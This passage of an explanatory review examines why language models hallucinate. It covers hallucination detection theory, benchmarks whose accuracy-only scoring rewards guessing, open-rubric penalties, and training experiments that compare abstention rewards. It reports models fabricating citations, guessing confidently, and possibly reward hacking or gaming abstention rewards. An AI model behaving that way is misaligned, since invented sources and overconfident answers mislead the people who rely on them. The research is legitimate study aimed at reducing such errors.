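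The models therefore contain information about unanswerable questions that they do not fully use. However, the improved decisions were still wrong almost one time in five. The experiment also left out wrong answers to answerable questions. A question about a stranger's birthday is answerable, even if the model never learned the date. A model can often recognise from the prompt alone that a passage lacks an answer or that nobody could know it. Recognising a gap in its own knowledge may be harder. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work that found circuits for recognising familiar names and traced some hallucinations to errors in those circuits.

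### What a detector can learn from true statements

If a detector could flag every falsehood, a model could abstain on exactly those answers without losing any correct ones. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Montasser, Sous and Velegkas study when detection is possible, using a game like the one for language generation. The detector receives true statements one at a time and can check whether a model is able to output any given statement. After some finite time, it must always judge correctly whether the model can output anything false. They prove that a detector can do this only when a learner could identify the true language from the same examples, which is impossible for most infinite lists of candidate languages.

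An example with integers shows why. The candidates are the same as in Gold's game, from "0 and upwards" to all integers, and the model can output any integer. The adversary again reveals a new lowest number each time the detector declares that the model hallucinates. The detector has to keep declaring this, because the lowest number so far might be the true minimum. Every integer eventually appears, so the model never hallucinates, but the detector gives the wrong verdict infinitely many times.

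Karbasi and colleagues use a different example, in which each candidate is the set of all multiples of some number. They say that no detector exists for it. This appears to be a mistake, though it doesn't affect their theorem. The greatest common divisor of the revealed numbers eventually identifies the true set, so by that theorem detection is possible.

Labeled falsehoods remove the obstacle. If the detector eventually sees every possible statement labeled true or false, it can start by assuming that the model never hallucinates, then permanently change its verdict once it sees a falsehood that the model can output. This works for every countable list, but it amounts to checking every statement, and a favourable verdict is never final because the next label might overturn it. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labeled falsehoods a detector needs and what happens when some labels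 are wrong.

The theorem is about judging everything a model could output. To abstain, a model only has to judge the answer it is about to give, and it can abstain when in doubt. The database abstains without any detector, so the theorem doesn't rule out reliable abstention. It does give a reason to train detectors on labeled errors. Karbasi and colleagues point to a 2023 study by Azaria and Mitchell, who trained a classifier on a model's internal activity using sentences labeled true or false. The classifier did much better than methods based on the probability of the text. Nguyen and colleagues also trained their small network on labels, which marked each question as answerable or not.

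### Ignorance and false belief

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, a sign that it might not know the answer. A model with no information about a date spreads its probability over many possibilities, so its answers change from one attempt to the next. A developer can detect this kind of ignorance by having the model answer twice, and have it abstain if the answers differ, as Kalai and colleagues do in the *Nature* paper.

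A model has a false belief if it puts most of its probability on one wrong answer. This can happen when the training text repeats a misconception more often than the correction. The model may then give the wrong answer as consistently as it would give a fact it had learned well. Unless something else the model has learned contradicts the belief, only outside evidence, such as a reliable document or a user's correction, can reveal the mistake.

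A model can give consistent answers to questions on which it should abstain. In a small experiment, Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, built a gate that blocked answers with too little support. The gate measured whether repeated answers agreed, whether they survived a rewording of the question, and how much they overlapped with the supplied text. In ten of the 50 test questions, two supplied sources contradicted each other, and the right response was to abstain. With the gate in place, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still answered seven of the ten. Their answers looked consistent and well supported because they repeatedly followed the same source.

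Instructing these two models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient stopped all of those errors, but each model then also abstained on one of the ten answerable questions. The test was tiny and the models were old by 2026, but the weakness it exposed is general, because a model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly. Nguyen and colleagues also tried semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies. Its average AUROC for recognising unanswerable questions was about 0.53, barely better than chance.

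Models can also be confidently wrong about things they know. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describes models that had the correct knowledge but still gave wrong answers, sometimes with a high probability and little variation in meaning. *HACK* (2025) found that between 9% and 43% of such errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. Many correct answers came with low certainty, so a certainty cut-off would let some of these errors through while discarding correct answers. These errors differ from false beliefs because the model contains the correct information, and a better signal might reveal it.

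Asking a model how confident it is doesn't solve the problem. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 and found that self-reported confidence did not reliably separate correct answers from hallucinated ones. In one setting of a DeepSeek model, average confidence was nearly the same for both.

Leading models also answered too often when the prompt stated how much credit an abstention would earn. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 this way on SimpleQA questions. When an abstention earned 75% of the credit for a correct answer, all four models scored less than they would have by always abstaining. The same happened at 90%. At 75%, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right, but more than a quarter of the answers each model gave were wrong. The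 result doesn't establish whether the models lacked a good signal of when they were likely to be wrong or failed to act on one, but the work on the commit-abstain circuit suggests that at least some of the problem is a failure to act.

### What remains inevitable

If "I don't know" counts as a valid response, a system can avoid hallucinating. Computability then limits which questions the system can answer, as in Imamura's result about mathematical proof. The theorem about base models still holds, but it sets no minimum hallucination rate for an assistant that abstains whenever it lacks information.

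A general assistant usually runs some risk of error when it answers questions that nobody has checked in advance, because the evidence it relies on may be incomplete or misleading. This claim is weaker than inevitability. The assistant can reduce the risk by abstaining more often, but it will also lose correct answers unless it has a perfect signal of which answers are correct. The trade-off has no fixed minimum error rate, and a better signal improves it. For example, a model with a good signal loses almost nothing by abstaining when asked for a stranger's birthday, since its guess would nearly always have been wrong.

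False beliefs are harder to remove. Kalai and colleagues are right that a model can abstain when uncertain, but this does not prevent wrong answers in which it is confident. No theorem sets a minimum for these errors either. How many remain depends on what the model learned, how often someone corrected it, and whether it can check its answers against a reliable source.

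## The argument that accuracy-only grading rewards guessing

Post-training gives developers a chance to teach a model to say "I don't know", and it has reduced hallucinations. Yet assistants still make up birthdays and dissertation titles. Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on the way developers test their models. Their argument has four steps:

- Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention.
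- Under that rule, abstaining is never the best response.
- Developers use test scores to decide which models and training methods to keep.
- Guessing therefore survives post-training.

The *Nature* paper compares language models to students who answer every exam question because a blank earns no marks. Students learn outside school that bluffing can have bad consequences, but the paper describes models as "always in exam mode". This argument applies whenever a model is unsure, whatever the reason, so it doesn't depend on the theorem about base models.

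### Why a guess beats a blank

Suppose a question has a finite set *R* of plausible responses, and the responses in a smaller set *A* are abstentions. A grader *g* gives each response either 0 or 1. Kalai and colleagues call the grader binary if it gives 0 to every abstention and 1 to at least one other response. The model doesn't know which answer earns the point, so they represent its beliefs as a probability distribution ρ over possible graders. Their Observation 1 states that, whatever those beliefs are, no abstention has the highest expected score:

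*A* ∩ argmax<sub>*r* ∈ *R*</sub> E<sub>*g* ~ ρ</sub>[*g*(*r*)] = ∅

In the proof, every possible grader gives the point to at least one answer, so the answers' chances of being right add up to at least 1. Since there are finitely many answers, at least one has a chance above zero. Its expected score equals that chance, which is higher than the 0 that an abstention always scores.

The strength of the incentive to guess depends on how likely the guess is to be right. On 1,000 questions about strangers' birthdays, guessing adds an average of fewer than three correct answers and about 997 wrong ones. If the model's best answer has a 40% chance of being right, guessing on 1,000 questions adds about 400 correct answers and 600 wrong ones. Accuracy-only grading therefore discourages caution most where a model has partial knowledge.

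Better search tools do not remove the incentive to guess. Some questions have no answer to find, and whenever a search finds nothing useful, guessing still scores better than abstaining.

### What ten benchmarks reward

To support the claim that most tests work this way, Kalai and colleagues examined four leaderboards, mostly in June 2025. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard combine existing tests, while SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam each rank models on a single test of their own. The preprint classifies the ten tests used across the four leaderboards as follows.

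| Benchmark | What it tests | Scoring | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | Multiple choice | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | Multiple choice | None |
| IFEval | Following instructions | Automatic checks | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Match with the known answer | None |
| WildBench | Requests from real users | Marks out of 10 | Partial |
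| BBH | 23 difficult tasks | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MATH (level 5) | Competition mathematics | Match with the known answer | None |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | Multiple choice | None |
| SWE-bench | Repairing real software | Whether the repair passes tests | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert academic questions | Multiple choice or match with the known answer | None |

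Even WildBench may favour bluffing. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 marks to a response that doesn't help the user meaningfully, which could include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a fair response that contains factual errors or hallucinations. WildBench and three of the mathematics and academic tests also use language models as graders, and these sometimes accept long wrong answers, so even a wrong guess can earn credit.

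Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, based on the confidence models give for their answers. This metric does not count hallucinations, since a model that got every answer wrong but gave each 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero.

Ten tests from four leaderboards are not a representative sample of everything developers measure. HELM alone includes hundreds of evaluations, and in some of them "I don't know" is the correct answer. In one, the model has to identify who probably planted a bomb, given only that a Christian and a Muslim both fled the scene. Abstaining hardly makes sense on some other tests in the table, such as IFEval, which includes tasks like writing a summary of at least 300 words with no commas. Still, companies choose to publicise these tests. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI has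 published results on all three.

Kalai and colleagues think that adding a separate hallucination test, while leaving these tests unchanged, would have little effect. They contrast hallucination with a minor habit, starting too many replies with "Certainly". One test can fix that habit because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests. Abstaining lowers a model's score on every test that measures only accuracy, so one hallucination test would discourage guessing while all the others still rewarded it. Hallucination tests do exist, but Stanford's 2025 *AI Index* reported that they had "struggled to gain traction within the AI community".

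### Two small models on SimpleQA

The main published example compares two of OpenAI's smaller models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini. In OpenAI's figures for a similar pair, the older model scored slightly higher on accuracy but made almost three times as many errors. For the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues reran SimpleQA, first with the questions alone and then with an instruction never to abstain.

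| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When the prompt contains only the question, o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini's, but its error rate is more than three times as high. When both models have to guess instead of abstaining, GPT-5-mini's accuracy is 1.6 points higher. GPT-5-mini could therefore answer at least as many questions correctly as o4-mini, but it scored lower on the usual accuracy measure because it abstained so often.

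The figures also give a rough idea of how well GPT-5-mini chose when to abstain. When told to guess, it answered about an additional 62% of the questions. Accuracy rose by 5.8 points and the error rate by 55.9 points, so only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave when free to abstain. The guesses it withheld were therefore mostly wrong, but withholding them lowered its accuracy score.

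But the example also counts against the argument's third step. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored lower than its predecessor on this measure, so developers do not always keep the model that guesses most. Kalai and colleagues accept that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. They are best read as claiming that accuracy-only grading slows this progress without preventing it.

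### Setting the price of a wrong answer

The remedy they propose starts from an old idea, taking marks off for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). As in Chow's rule, that break-even probability is the correctness threshold, *t*. Solving for the penalty gives

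*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

| Threshold (*t*) | Penalty (*L*) | Expected score of an answer that is 60% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

The preprint gives the penalty for *t* = 0.75 as 2, which is a misprint. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above 67%.

A penalty of 1 produces the net score, which the AA-Omniscience leaderboard also uses. It discourages answers that are less than 50% likely to be right. A 50% threshold is better than a threshold of zero, but it would be far too low for some medical questions and perhaps too high for a pub quiz.

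Examiners can create the same incentive by giving partial credit for abstentions instead of deducting points for errors. A correct answer then scores 1, an abstention scores *t* and a wrong answer scores 0. Subtracting *t* from all three scores and dividing by 1 − *t* gives 1, 0 and −*L*, so the two systems always rank models in the same order. Kalai and colleagues mostly use partial credit because they find it easier to understand.

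The raw scores can be misleading, though, because a model that never answers earns 90% of the marks at *t* = 0.9, only 10 points less than a perfect model. With penalties, a model that never answers scores 0 at every threshold.

### Telling the model the rule

India's JEE and NEET entrance exams deduct marks for errors, as did older versions of the American SAT, and candidates know the rule before they start. By contrast, researchers who penalised language models for errors usually applied the penalty afterwards without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in every question, a format called an open rubric in the *Nature* paper, whereas a closed rubric leaves the rule out.

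With a closed rubric, developers have to agree on how bad an error is, and no single model can be best under every penalty unless it is always right. A model that guesses more often does better when the penalty is small and worse when it is large. With an open rubric, one model could be the best at every threshold by guessing only when that raises its expected score and abstaining otherwise. The preprint calls this ability behavioural calibration. A tester can check for it by comparing a model's correct and wrong answers at several thresholds, without asking the model to state a probability.

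The second part of the proposal is to add these rules to the tests that developers already care about, such as SWE-bench. A developer could then adopt a method that reduces hallucinations without dropping on the main leaderboards.

### The experiment in *Nature*

To test this, Kalai and colleagues checked whether each kind of rubric would favour a simple method for reducing hallucinations. They used all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA and four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers each question twice and judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if they don't, it says "I don't know".

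The table shows average scores without the check, then with it. Under a closed rubric, the model is given only the question, and both scores are for the same answers.

| Model | Closed, no penalty (accuracy) | Closed, penalty 1 | Open, no penalty | Open, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
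| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

For GPT-5, the check lowered ordinary accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, however, it raised the score from 0.05 to 0.28. That score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the table implies that errors fell from about 44% of questions to about 14%. Per 100 questions, GPT-5 made roughly 30 fewer errors and gave 7 fewer correct answers.

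The check also lowered the other models' accuracy. It was least efficient for Gemini 3 Pro, which lost about one correct answer for every two errors it avoided. But when the question stated the rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty.

With a penalty of zero, the rule was never to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with one in which the model picked the better of its two answers. They could do this because an open rubric makes it clear when guessing is appropriate. The improvement at zero penalty shows that a system can adapt its method to the stated rule, but it doesn't show that abstaining no longer lowers accuracy.

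Stating the rule without any check also raised scores. At a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. When the models were told to guess, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose the most, from 0.37 to 0.46. Much of the gap between Claude and GPT-5 on the ordinary test therefore came from Claude's greater caution.

But the models were still overconfident. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which correspond to the abstention credits of 75% and 90% mentioned earlier.

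The experiment shows that accuracy scores would discourage a developer from using a method that works, and that open rubrics would not. It did not involve training or selecting a model, and the paper does not measure how often developers choose methods based on these scores.

### Whether models follow a stated rule

An open rubric measures caution properly only if the model can follow the rule. With one exception, the four models in the *Nature* experiment abstained more as the threshold rose. In other tests, models adjusted their behavior much less.

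Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models questions from school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. They told the models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, allowed them to abstain, and asked them to maximise their expected score. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. With a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. A model that answers every question and gets 10% wrong scores about −9 points per question.

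The wording may explain part of the difference. Kalai and colleagues told the models the probability below which they should abstain, whereas a model given only the penalty has to work out that threshold. It may also be easier for a model to detect that it lacks an answer on SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested the *Nature* wording on 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of factual questions on average. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it lowered the rate by less than one percentage point with that instruction and by 5.5 points without it.

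Some decisions were also inconsistent. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 should also decline it at 0.9, unless the rule has changed its estimate of how likely it is to be right. In the worst case, a model reversed its decisions in this way on 40% of the questions at some point in the range of thresholds.

Moon then gave the models a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct and the threshold, so they only had to compare the probability with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.04. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better on this exercise but still barely adjusted their own abstentions to the threshold.

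These models were abstaining on questions they could have gained points by answering, though very frequent abstention might be sensible for a model that knows little. Moon took each model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be true, corrected the estimate using questions with known answers, and applied the threshold outside the model. At a threshold of 0.5, this system answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right, while only 7% were answered with the "I abstain" line. The method depended heavily on the questions used for the correction. When estimates were corrected on one set of trivia questions and applied to another, it scored worse than always abstaining at a threshold of 0.75.

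These were small models, and the frontier models in the *Nature* experiment did respond to the threshold. But the results show that a high abstention rate on an open-rubric test may come from the phrasing of the prompt, so a tester also needs to check that abstention rises with the threshold and that the model abstains on the right questions.

### Test scores and training rewards

One objection to the argument's third step is that models do not receive leaderboard scores during training, and a developer can reward honesty in post-training whatever the leaderboards measure. OpenAI concedes in its post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

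Kalai and colleagues reply that scores influence development indirectly, through the choice of data, model designs and training methods. If a team tries two training methods and keeps the one with the higher accuracy, it may select for guessing without training on the test. Such a team might discard the consistency check, for example.

A more direct reply is that some training rewards use the same scoring rule as the benchmarks. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a standard way to train models on mathematics and code, an automatic checker decides whether each answer is correct. Mohamadi and colleagues point out that the usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that abstaining earns no more than a wrong answer. Observation 1 therefore applies to this reward directly, whether or not leaderboards influence training.

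Rewards based on human preferences can have a similar effect. Developers train a separate reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* notes that human raters often favour confident, fluent answers over hedged ones, and the reward model learns this bias.

So the objection is partly right. Changing the leaderboards would not be enough if developers kept training with rewards that have the same flaw. The objection also reveals a gap in the explanation of hallucinated birthdays. During training, a wild guess about a birthday almost never earns a reward, so the reward barely encourages such guesses directly. The habit of guessing may instead spread from questions where the model had partial knowledge and guessing was often rewarded, but Observation 1 doesn't prove this.

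### What users want and what checking costs

Another objection is that companies may have commercial reasons to prefer a model that guesses. According to a column from the New Mexico broadcaster KRWG (2026), which summarises an article in *Science*, saying "I don't know" would be financially devastating because users would move to a rival that gave definite answers, even wrong ones. If so, a stronger incentive to guess would remain even after benchmarks were improved.

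The column offers no data on how users behave, and the size of the effect probably depends on the product. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions, but these are obscure and deliberately hard for models, so it would presumably abstain less in everyday use. A lawyer whom a court has fined for citing invented cases may also prefer a cautious model. An open rubric suits customers who want either kind of model, because it rewards a model that can be bold or cautious on request, but it can't make a company choose caution if a bolder model sells better.

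In the same column, Hao Peng of the University of Illinois predicts that even models trained to say "I don't know" would probably "game the system". A fixed reward for abstaining encourages this, because a model can collect it on questions it could have answered. Under the formula for *t*, a model that knows its chances of being right gains nothing this way, because abstaining on a question it is likely to get right lowers its expected score. A model that estimates its chances poorly could still learn to abstain too much.

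Checking answers also costs money. The method in the *Nature* experiment requires two answers and a comparison, while an ordinary chatbot produces one answer. The whole experiment cost $2,778.56, which a guide to the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, breaks down by model (though it lists GPT-5.2 where the paper has GPT-5). Dividing each model's cost by the number of questions and scoring rules gives roughly 4 cents per checked answer for Grok 4 and 0.7 cents for Claude Opus 4.5. That is little to spend on a legal question, but it would add up to a large sum for a free service with hundreds of millions of users.

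Kalai and colleagues say they chose the check because it is simple, and that more efficient methods exist. A model that learned during training when to abstain would not need a second answer. The extra computation is therefore more a reason to object to this check than to changing how tests are scored.

### When nobody states a threshold

People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. A model might learn to abstain when a test mentions a 75% threshold but keep guessing when someone asks a question without one. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that closed rubrics are closer to real use in this respect. They add that a closed test with suitable penalties could measure whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be, which an open test can't.

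In some products, the developer could state the threshold for the user. The preprint suggests putting the rule in the system message, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. A hospital could set the threshold at 0.9 and a quiz app at zero. This would work only for models that obey the threshold, which the small models in Moon's study did not.

A general assistant would still need a sensible default penalty for wrong answers. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they give no numbers, and any penalty greater than zero would fit that ranking.

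A model can also express uncertainty honestly without saying "I don't know", by giving a vaguer answer in which it has high confidence, such as "sometime in autumn", or by explaining which part of its answer is doubtful. Kalai and colleagues call their three categories (right, wrong and "I don't know") a "false trichotomy", but defend them as better than grading answers only as right or wrong.

### Errors that no scoring rule repairs

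Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the whole approach. They argue that a transformer, the design behind current language models, only continues patterns in text and has no access to the world the text describes. Where its training data are thin, it fills the gaps with plausible text. On their view, it can't decide to withhold an answer, because it must always produce another token and nothing inside it tracks which information it lacks. Rewards can change the style of its output but not this underlying process.

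The point about tokens is weak, because "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to produce it, but they regard this as just another learned pattern, unconnected to any knowledge of what the model doesn't know. The evidence on confidence signals contradicts the strong version of that claim. Models can partly predict which questions they will answer correctly, and most of the questions GPT-5-mini declined to answer were ones it would have got wrong. Whatever this signal consists of, it is far from perfect but accurate enough for rewards to train a model to use it.

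Their remedy is a "Licensing Oracle", a separate program that compares each claim with a structured store of facts and forces the system to abstain if the claim fails. They report that it prevented every false answer in their tests, and infer that only an external check can eliminate hallucination. The result shows that such a check can work where the store covers the subject. But their experiment didn't test changing the rewards, so it doesn't rule out that doing so would help. The oracle also relies on abstention, which earns no credit on an accuracy-only test.

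A more modest version of the objection, which is harder to answer, is that some errors come from ignorance, and no scoring rule can teach a model a birthday that its training data lacked. Kalai and colleagues agree, and their theory traces such errors to pretraining. Scoring affects whether the model then invents a date or admits that it doesn't know. Presenting the work in December 2025, Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. That would require a model to recognise every gap in its knowledge and every false belief, which a change of incentives can't guarantee.

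It is therefore an empirical question how much of today's hallucination comes from poor incentives and how much from models' inability to recognise their own ignorance. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them empirically. Comparing GPT-5-mini with o4-mini cannot settle the question, because OpenAI changed much more between them than the reward for abstaining. A cleaner test would start with one model and change only that reward.

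## Experiments that vary the training or the reward

Copies of one model start with the same knowledge, so if researchers train them on the same questions with different rewards, a large difference in their error rates must come from the reward. If an accuracy-only reward raises the error rate above the original model's, the reward causes hallucinations. If the error rate stays the same under that reward but falls under one that penalises errors, accuracy-only training merely fails to remove existing hallucinations.

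The best-known early evidence is the decline in GPT-4's calibration after reinforcement learning. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 as evidence that the usual training objectives often erode calibration. But the decline doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, and a model can become overconfident without giving more wrong answers.

### Fake citations before and after post-training

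Zain Naboulsi of the company Sparq compared more stages of training in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (November 2026). Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for. A model would do this if training rewarded it for answers that looked well sourced and it learned to invent sources. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and analysis before querying any model, so the results could not influence the choice of tests.

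The 900 questions covered American federal case law, medicine and other academic research. A third called for citations to well-known works, a third for real but rarely cited ones, and a third had no correct citation because the work did not exist. The experiment used three open-weight models (ones anyone can download) with 8, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each came in four successive versions: the base model, the model after it had learned to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), the model after training on preferences between answers, and the final release.

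On the questions about obscure works, the estimated share of responses with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for final releases. When Naboulsi added three more models, the figures were 8.1% and 44.8%. Base models had lower rates partly because they rarely cited anything. Only 5% of responses from the 13-billion-parameter base model contained a citation, compared with 76% from its final release.

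Most of the rise in fabrication came with supervised fine-tuning, before any reward was used. The odds of fabrication were about 10 times those of the base models after fine-tuning and about 17 times after preference training, and the last stage added nothing. Reinforcement learning is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, although example answers that nearly always contain sources could also teach models to fabricate.

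Naboulsi also varied the prompt without changing the models. Asking for at least two citations raised the fabrication rate of post-trained models from 34.2% to 73.7% but lowered that of base models from 9.0% to 0.8%, so the two changes differed by 47.8 percentage points. With the three extra models the difference was 41.5 points, though one of them, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, also fabricated much more when asked for citations. Longer answers don't explain the effect, because asking post-trained models for citations led to a fabrication rate about 28 points higher than asking them for a long answer without mentioning sources.

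Post-training raised the odds of fabrication about as steeply for well-known works as for obscure ones. Naboulsi had predicted a larger rise for obscure works, where a real source exists but the model is unlikely to remember it. With the original 12 models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With 15 models, the chance was 83%, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction to the prediction.

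A further test used a simple automatic judge that compared responses on features such as the number of citations and whether the authors' names seemed plausible, without checking that the works existed. It rated the final release above the base model in 86% of pairs, but in only 52% of pairs where both responses had the same number of citations. A careless grader who rewarded the number of sources would therefore favour the models that fabricate more, but this doesn't establish that the real training rewards worked that way.

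Naboulsi answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven". Post-trained models are better at following instructions, and a model that tries to supply two sources without being able to check them will sometimes invent them, even if no reward favoured invention. The study can't rule this out because it compared finished models and never changed a reward. The rates are also uncertain, because a hand check of 150 citations found that about 22% of those the automated system had labelled fabricated were real.

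### Two rewards for the same model

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two rewards by training copies of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion) on CRAG, a set of factual questions. Under the accuracy-only reward, a correct answer scored 1 and anything else, including "I don't know", scored −1. The other reward differed only in scoring an abstention 0, which makes it the net score used as a training reward.

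The table gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in that order, averaged over CRAG and three question sets not used in training.

| Model | Before this training | Accuracy-only reward | Abstention earns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, from memory | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |
| Qwen, from memory | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |
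| Llama, with documents | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |
| Qwen, with documents | 38.6 / 46.5 / 14.9 | 47.9 / 50.1 / 2.0 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8 |

The accuracy-only reward almost eliminated abstention. When Llama answered from memory, its accuracy rose by 4.6 points and its error rate by 10.2 points, so the reward caused some hallucinations. But Llama was already wrong on 53% of questions before this training, so most of the errors were not new. Earlier incentives may have caused some of the existing errors, since Wei and colleagues started with a finished assistant rather than a base model. When Llama had documents to read, the accuracy-only reward lowered its error rate, presumably because the model learned to use the documents better.

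The two rewards produced a much larger difference. For Llama answering from memory, giving abstentions 0 instead of −1 reduced the error rate by 42.8 points and accuracy by 5.7 points. If both copies of the model knew the same facts, only about 12% of the guesses withheld by the copy trained with 0 would have been right. This is strong evidence that the training scoring rule affects how often a model hallucinates, at least in models of this size.

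Training by imitation, without any reward, had even worse results. When Wei and colleagues trained Llama to reproduce the correct answers to the CRAG questions, it stopped abstaining, its accuracy fell, and it answered 75.2% of questions wrongly from memory. They suggest that training a model to give answers it doesn't know teaches it to go beyond its knowledge. This fits the jump in fake citations after supervised fine-tuning, so changing the reward alone may not be enough if the example answers never include "I don't know".

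Llama also abstained more often on new questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries that played no part in the training, its error rate from memory fell from 49.2% to 30.9% while its accuracy stayed at about 44%. Wei and colleagues also tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where errors fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and accuracy rose slightly, from 83.0% to 84.6%. It abstained on only 2.7% of these problems. A model that had only learned to say "I don't know" more often would have abstained on many problems it could solve.

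The method also lowered the average error rate of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 28.6% to 21.0%, while accuracy stayed at about 51%. Wei and colleagues give no results for a copy of that size rewarded only for accuracy, so the improvement can't be credited to the reward alone. The improvement was also smaller than for the 8-billion-parameter model, which had more errors to remove.

The effect of a reward depends on the grader that assigns it. Wei and colleagues normally used a language model to decide whether an answer was correct. When they replaced it with a simple rule-based check, the trained model abstained on nearly everything. Its error rate was 3.6%, but judging by its published score, it got almost nothing right. The check probably rejected correct answers in unexpected wording, so answering would have earned less reward on average than abstaining.

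### How much an abstention should earn

If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention *r*, answering earns more on average than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above (1 + *r*)/2, so raising *r* should make a model more cautious. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training Granite 3.3 (2 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 billion) on multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. The results are again percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

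| Reward for abstaining (*r*) | Answer if more likely to be right than | Granite, 2 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41 |

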